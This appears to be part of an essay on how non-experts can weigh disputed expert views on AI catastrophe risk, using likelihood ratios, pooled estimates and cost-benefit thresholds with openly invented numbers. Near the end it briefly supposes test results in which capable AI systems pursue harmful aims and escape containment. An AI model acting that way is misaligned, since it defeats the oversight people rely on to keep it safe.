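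Outsiders can do better than chance on some scientific questions. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged whether 27 well-known findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they knew how strong the original evidence was. If they were equally good at recognising sound and unsound findings, those rates give likelihood ratios of about 1.4 and 2. But the findings were about human behaviour, which everyone knows something about, and nobody has comparable experience of superhuman AI.

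People can also learn whom to trust without understanding the subject. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) built simulated agents from 376 Americans' probability estimates for 1,200 general-knowledge claims, one agent per person. In every round, each agent picked a claim and another agent to consult, then learned whether the claim was true. Agents became more likely to consult whoever had been closer to the truth. After 1,000 rounds of a typical run, the agents consulted most were largely the accurate ones, with a correlation of about 0.81. Agents found the accurate ones faster when they pooled their experience. The method only works if agents learn the truth after each round, so it could teach an outsider whom to trust about next year's AI models, but not about extinction.

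In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann argues that outsiders can rely on just two cues. They can assume that working scientists have some expertise, because science normally selects its members through training, competition and criticism, and they can believe what most of them agree on. He thinks the other cues are of little use, partly because a quack may debate as well as an expert. Grundmann's two cues give outsiders a good answer to Levy on climate change, where scientists largely agree, but not on AI risk, where they don't.

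### Anderson's criteria and other rules of thumb

Journalists face the outsider's problem every day. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (2025), a paper for the Reuters Institute, the science journalist Jon Kåre Time collects rules of thumb that might help them. One of them, from the philosopher Michel Croce, is that reliable experts match their confidence to the quality of their reasons. Experts who give a probability of 0% or 99% on a question that nobody has been able to test will struggle to meet that standard.

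Outsiders can also check whether a scientific dispute is still active, as the sociologist Harry Collins suggests. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, refused to give the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV, citing "a huge volume of scientific literature" on its dangers. Collins points out that anyone who could search a medical database would have found few critical papers, most of them out of date. An outsider who makes the same check on AI risk will find that the dispute is still very active.

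The most detailed rules come from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. She is far more optimistic than Levy, and thinks a high-school education and an internet connection are enough to apply her criteria:

- **Expertise.** Anderson ranks people on eight levels, from laypeople through scientists in other fields to active researchers and, at the top, leaders of the field with major prizes. Testimony deserves more weight at each level, especially at the top three.
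- **Honesty.** Conflicts of interest, past fraud, cherry-picked data and misrepresentation of opponents all count against an expert.
- **Responsibility.** It is a bad sign if experts avoid peer review, go to the press before they have made their case to colleagues, or repeat a claim without answering a public refutation.
- **Consensus.** Outsiders can look for it in reviews of published research, surveys of experts, and reports by leading scientific bodies.

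Anderson shows that her criteria separate climate scientists from most of their critics. The criteria are less helpful with AI. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all belong on her top level of expertise. Yudkowsky, who has no degree, would be on the bottom level, although he helped found the study of AI safety. Anderson gives the most weight to consensus, and she advises laypeople to suspend judgment where there is none.

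The political theorist Alfred Moore told Time that "there are no shortcuts." He thinks journalists overstep if they pick winners in expert disputes, but they can't stay neutral because they have to decide whom to interview and how to describe each position. Outsiders also have to choose whether to defer to the middle of expert opinion, judge the question for themselves, or suspend judgment.

### Deferring to the middle

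*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should nearly always adopt the view that an idealised consensus of experts would hold, whatever they personally find convincing. In Lewis's first example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard each other's reasons, but Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice only 40%. A bystander who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, having no reason to favour either. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because neither is more likely to have made the mistake.

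Averaging also cancels out individual errors. If guesses scatter independently around the truth, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of 100 guesses is typically off by about a tenth as much as a single guess.

Lewis accepts that people who defer will be wrong whenever a maverick is right, but points out that they will be right in the more numerous cases where the maverick is wrong. Even the people best known for backing unpopular truths seem to him to be right more often than chance but less than half the time.

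Deference works badly when it isn't clear whom to defer to. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether vastly more powerful explosives were on the way. Explosives experts would generally have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. An outsider asking about AI could take the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, or the LEAP panel's 2% or 10%, depending on the speed of progress. The two surveys also covered different outcomes. Deference is also slow. The LEAP panel finished answering before the July hack, so anyone who simply adopts its median ignores whatever the experts have learned since.

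If everybody deferred, nobody would look for new evidence. Lewis therefore suggests that people keep two estimates, one based only on their own reasoning and another that also takes their peers' views into account. He suggests they publish the first, so that others can combine it with their own, and believe the second. He concedes that his rule seems to require him to abandon it, because few specialists in the philosophy of disagreement accept such strong deference, and he asks for an exception.

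### Judging for oneself

The best argument for relying on one's own judgment is that nobody can avoid it completely. Even to defer, an outsider must decide who the experts are, and Lewis agrees that this takes some judgment. Experts on AI risk also have less of an advantage over outsiders than doctors or engineers do, because none has a record of being right about superhuman AI. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that judging a field from outside is defensible more often than most philosophers think. But they say it requires relevant skills and evidence, as well as a good sense of when and to whom to defer, and an outsider may have none of these.

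Newcomers also tend to overrate arguments that are new to them. Lewis gives the example of a student whose first economics course seems to prove that a minimum wage must hurt low-paid workers. Economists all know that argument, yet the 38 who were polled were fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would reduce low-skilled employment. Someone new to AI risk might likewise find it obvious that people can switch off a dangerous machine, or that a very clever machine would seek power. Experts on both sides have heard both arguments and still disagree.

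Lewis asks outsiders who dismiss the experts as biased, "How are you better?" An amateur may share the experts' biases and lack their knowledge. Outsiders' own judgment is also unstable, especially among newcomers like those in the Harvard audience.

### Suspending judgment

Anderson's advice to wait for a consensus keeps outsiders from believing whichever expert they heard last. It is also honest, since outsiders who can't tell whether Hinton or LeCun is right have no reason to pretend they can.

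But suspending judgment is no guide to what to do. In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral student who researches AI risk put the chance of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years at between 5% and 95%, and the chance of a permanent catastrophe if it arrived at between 0.1% and 95%. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.005% and multiplying the high ends gives 90%, so the combined range includes nearly every view anyone holds. Waiting for experts to agree could also mean waiting until a catastrophe has settled the question. In the meantime, a voter who takes no position on a safety law has the same effect on it as one who doesn't care.

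The student listed several things that would shift these estimates. One is the opinion of an expert who has carefully considered the opposing arguments, preferably one who disagrees with close associates. Another is a concession by either side. The student thought that many sceptics of AI risk, when read closely, concede a lot of what the worried experts say.

Outsiders can combine different policies. Lewis suggests that people could use their own judgment to work out which smaller questions a claim depends on, then defer to the relevant experts on each. His example is early scepticism about space travel. Astronomers and rocket scientists agreed on how much acceleration a spacecraft would need, but only the rocket scientists knew whether anyone could produce it. Similarly, an outsider could defer to AI developers, safety researchers and people who study governments, each on the step towards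 catastrophe that they know best. An outsider can also suspend judgment on whether a catastrophe will happen while giving it a rough probability, which they will need to make decisions.

### A worked example

Goldman doesn't explain how to combine his five cues. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, interpret him as telling novices to believe an expert who does better on the other four cues and isn't likely to be biased. That rule is easy to apply when all the cues favour the same person, but on AI risk they don't. Multiplying likelihood ratios lets novices give strong cues more weight than weak ones and combine cues that favour different experts.

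Suppose an outsider is judging the claim that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100 unless people take new precautions. The outsider starts with a probability of 2%, above the 1% starting point for predictions of the end of the world, because a global catastrophe is less extreme. The outsider then considers five pieces of evidence. All the numbers are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance of seeing it if the claim is false | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
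|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several partly independent groups of experts are worried | 90% | 30% | 3 | 5.8% |
| Other leading experts think the danger is negligible | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 3.0% |
| Worried experts have forecast AI progress slightly better | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 3.5% |
| Some insiders have given warnings at a cost to themselves | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 5.2% |
| The worried experts' arguments are coherent | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7.6% |

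The five ratios multiply to about 4, which raises the probability from 2% to 7.6%.

The outsider must estimate the percentages in each row taking the earlier rows as given, or the same evidence will be counted twice. For example, the insiders in the fourth row may also belong to the worried groups in the first, so their ratio of 1.5 should cover only what their sacrifice adds to their opinion. If the outsider also added Hinton's change of mind, with a ratio of 1.5, and an open letter, with a ratio of 2, the probability would rise to 20%, although Hinton and many of the signatories were already among the worried experts. Reassuring evidence can overlap in the same way. If the outsider instead counted Andrew Ng and a group of unworried engineers separately, at 0.5 each, the probability would fall back to 2%.

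The starting probability can also overlap with the cues. An outsider who starts from the LEAP panel's median has already counted the panel's opinion, and shouldn't then raise the estimate on the grounds that many of its members are worried.

The result is very sensitive to the ratios:

| Change to the ratios | Combined ratio | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Halve all five | 0.13 | 0.3% |
| Halve one | 2 | 4% |
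| No change | 4 | 7.6% |
| Double one | 8 | 14% |
| Double all five | 130 | 73% |

If each ratio is equally likely to need halving or doubling, the errors often cancel out. In 20 of the 32 possible combinations, the corrected probability is either 4% or 14%. But an outsider who finds AI frightening will probably skew all five ratios in one direction, and one who finds the subject silly will skew them in the other, so it is worth repeating the calculation with numbers that somebody on the other side would choose.

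The 7.6% estimate is only as precise as the guesses behind it, and "somewhere around 5 or 10%, but possibly much higher or lower" would be a fairer summary. Even so, doubling every ratio still leaves the estimate far below Yampolskiy's 99%, and halving them leaves it slightly above 0.1%, the generous reading of LeCun's view.

### Pooling experts' estimates

An outsider could also combine the experts' own probabilities. Suppose three experts answer exactly the same question with 0.1%, 5% and 50%. There are several reasonable ways to pool their answers:

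- The mean is (0.1 + 5 + 50) / 3 = 18.4%.
- The median is the middle estimate, 5%.
- The geometric mean of the odds is 3.6%. To find it, convert the estimates to odds of 1/999, 1/19 and 1, multiply them, and take the cube root. The result is odds of about 0.0375, which is a probability of 3.6%.

The mean is about five times the geometric result, although both come from the same three opinions. The table shows what happens when the estimates change.

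| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 50% | 18.4% | 5% | 3.6% |
| 0.0001%, 5%, 50% | 18.3% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0%, 5%, 50% | 18.3% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 99% | 34.7% | 5% | 14.8% |
| Nine estimates of 1% and one of 99% | 10.8% | 1% | 2.5% |

One high estimate can dominate the mean. In the last row, a single expert raises it from 1% to 10.8%. A very low estimate hardly affects the mean, but it can greatly reduce the geometric result. An estimate of exactly zero has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero, so including Jensen Huang's 0% would make the result zero whatever the other experts think. It would be better to ask him for the smallest probability he would bet on. Even then, the geometric result would depend heavily on whether he said one in a thousand or one in a million, and few people can tell such small probabilities apart.

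The median limits the influence of extreme estimates by ignoring how extreme they are. Even if the expert at 50% found alarming new evidence and moved to 99%, the median would stay at 5%.

The choice depends partly on why the experts disagree. The mean makes sense if the outsider thinks one of the three has the right answer but has no idea which. Giving each a one-in-three chance of being right produces an overall probability of 18.4%. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are reading the same evidence and each misjudges its strength. It also treats new evidence consistently. If new evidence doubles each expert's odds, the pooled odds double too. The mean would rise only to 25.5%, although doubling the odds of 18.4% gives 31%.

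None of these methods distinguishes independent experts from followers, who add nothing to their leader's opinion. If nine colleagues of the expert at 50% repeated that figure, the mean would rise from 18.4% to 42% and the median from 5% to 50%. An outsider should count such a group as roughly one expert.

A subtler problem arises when experts have already adjusted their estimates for one another's views. In Lewis's example, Adam says 80% and Beatrice says 40%, but she moves to 60% after hearing Adam's estimate. Charlie, who also thinks 40%, then averages Adam's 80%, Beatrice's 60% and his own 40%, and gets 60%. Their original estimates average 53%, so he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice. This is why Lewis wants experts to publish the number that reflects only their own reasoning.

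For most purposes an outsider can use the median and report the spread. If the mean and the geometric mean would lead to different decisions, the outsider should find out why the experts disagree before relying on any of the three.

### Acting without believing the warning

People insure their homes against fire without believing that they will burn down. A fire would be so costly that a small chance of one justifies the premium. In the same way, an outsider can think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still want precautions against it. On average, a precaution is worth its cost if:

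chance of the disaster × share of the risk removed × size of the loss > cost

Suppose the loss from a global catastrophe is 10,000 units, and three responses have the following costs and effects. These numbers are invented too.

| Response | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the chance of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of new models | 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| A coordinated slowdown | 100 | 20% | 5% |
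| A complete halt | 1,500 | 50% | 30% |

In the worked example, the probability of catastrophe ranged from 0.3% to 73% as the ratios changed. Testing is worth its cost across that whole range, so an outsider could support it without deciding whether Hinton or LeCun was right. The slowdown is worthwhile at 7.6% but not at 4%, so the case for it depends on guesses that outsiders can't make reliably. The halt is worthwhile only at a much higher probability, especially if the alternative is a slowdown. It would cost 1,400 units more than the slowdown and remove a further 30% of the risk, which is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 47%.

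Whether a precaution is worth its cost depends as much on the share of the risk it removes as on the probability that the danger is real. If testing removed 0.05% of the risk instead of 5%, it would be worth its cost only if that probability were above 20%.

### When precautions go wrong

People who fear a disaster tend to overlook the downsides of precautions, which makes the case for precaution easy to overstate. A slowdown in AI could delay useful discoveries. Suppose it causes a two-year delay in finding a cure for a disease that kills a million people a year. Two million people would die because of the delay. A global catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so if its probability is 1%, a slowdown that removes a fifth of the risk would save an average of 1.6 million lives, fewer than the delay would take. If the probability is 7.6%, it would save about 12 million. A precaution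 can also do harm directly, as the 1976 swine flu vaccination may have done.

A government that devotes more money and attention to AI risk has less of both for preparing for pandemics or preventing nuclear war, so a precaution is worth taking only if it does more good than the other uses of those resources. Some precautions also increase other risks. A slowdown in one country could give the lead to less careful developers elsewhere, and strict controls on who may build AI could concentrate power in a few companies or governments.

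The multiplication itself can mislead when the stakes are huge. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to return with an enormous reward. Whenever Pascal doubts him, the mugger promises more. However unlikely the promise, a large enough reward makes the expected gain exceed the contents of the wallet. Arguments about extinction can work the same way if they count all the people who might ever live. Multiplying the loss in the table by 1,000 to include future generations lowers the threshold for a complete halt from 30% to 0.03%, so almost any doubt about AI safety would justify one.

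A rule that lets whoever names the largest stakes win every argument can't be a good guide to action, though future people may well matter. An outsider can ask what evidence supports the probability, since "nobody can rule it out" is true of countless disasters. They can also check whether the same reasoning supports the opposite action. AI might one day prevent a plague that would otherwise kill everyone, so huge stakes could justify speeding up AI development as well as stopping it.

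This objection is strongest against extremely small probabilities. The 2023 survey's 5% median is much higher than the yearly chance of a fire in most homes, so people who take it seriously aren't in Pascal's position. An outsider who puts the risk at one in a billion, and supports drastic measures only because the stakes are so large, is much closer to that position.

### Evidence for costlier steps

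In the example, an outsider at 7.6% would need new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5 to reach the 30% at which a halt is better than doing nothing. To prefer a halt to a slowdown, they would need a ratio of about 11. More interviews with experts who are already worried couldn't provide that evidence, because the outsider has already counted their opinions.

Repeated tests might provide significant evidence of danger. Suppose several independent laboratories, including some run by sceptics, found that capable systems kept pursuing harmful aims and escaping containment that LeCun had approved in advance. If that result were 50% likely given a real danger and 5% likely otherwise, its likelihood ratio would be 10. It would also be significant if several unworried experts changed their minds, to their own disadvantage and for reasons they published. But some of them might be reacting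 to the same test results, so the outsider shouldn't simply multiply the two ratios.

Evidence about the precaution can matter as much as evidence about the danger. If inspectors could reliably detect secret training runs and the main AI-developing countries agreed to let them in, a slowdown might remove 40% of the risk instead of 20%. The level of risk needed to justify a slowdown would then fall from 5% to 2.5%, even if nobody became more worried about AI.

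While the evidence is weak, outsiders have reason to prefer steps that governments can reverse and that produce new information, such as independent testing. A temporary slowdown with a fixed review date is easier to undo than a permanent ban, although companies and officials may find reasons to extend it. The review should allow for looser rules as well as stricter ones. If the risk starts at 7.6%, favourable evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1/50 would bring it below 0.2%, at which point even the tests in the example would no longer be worth their cost.
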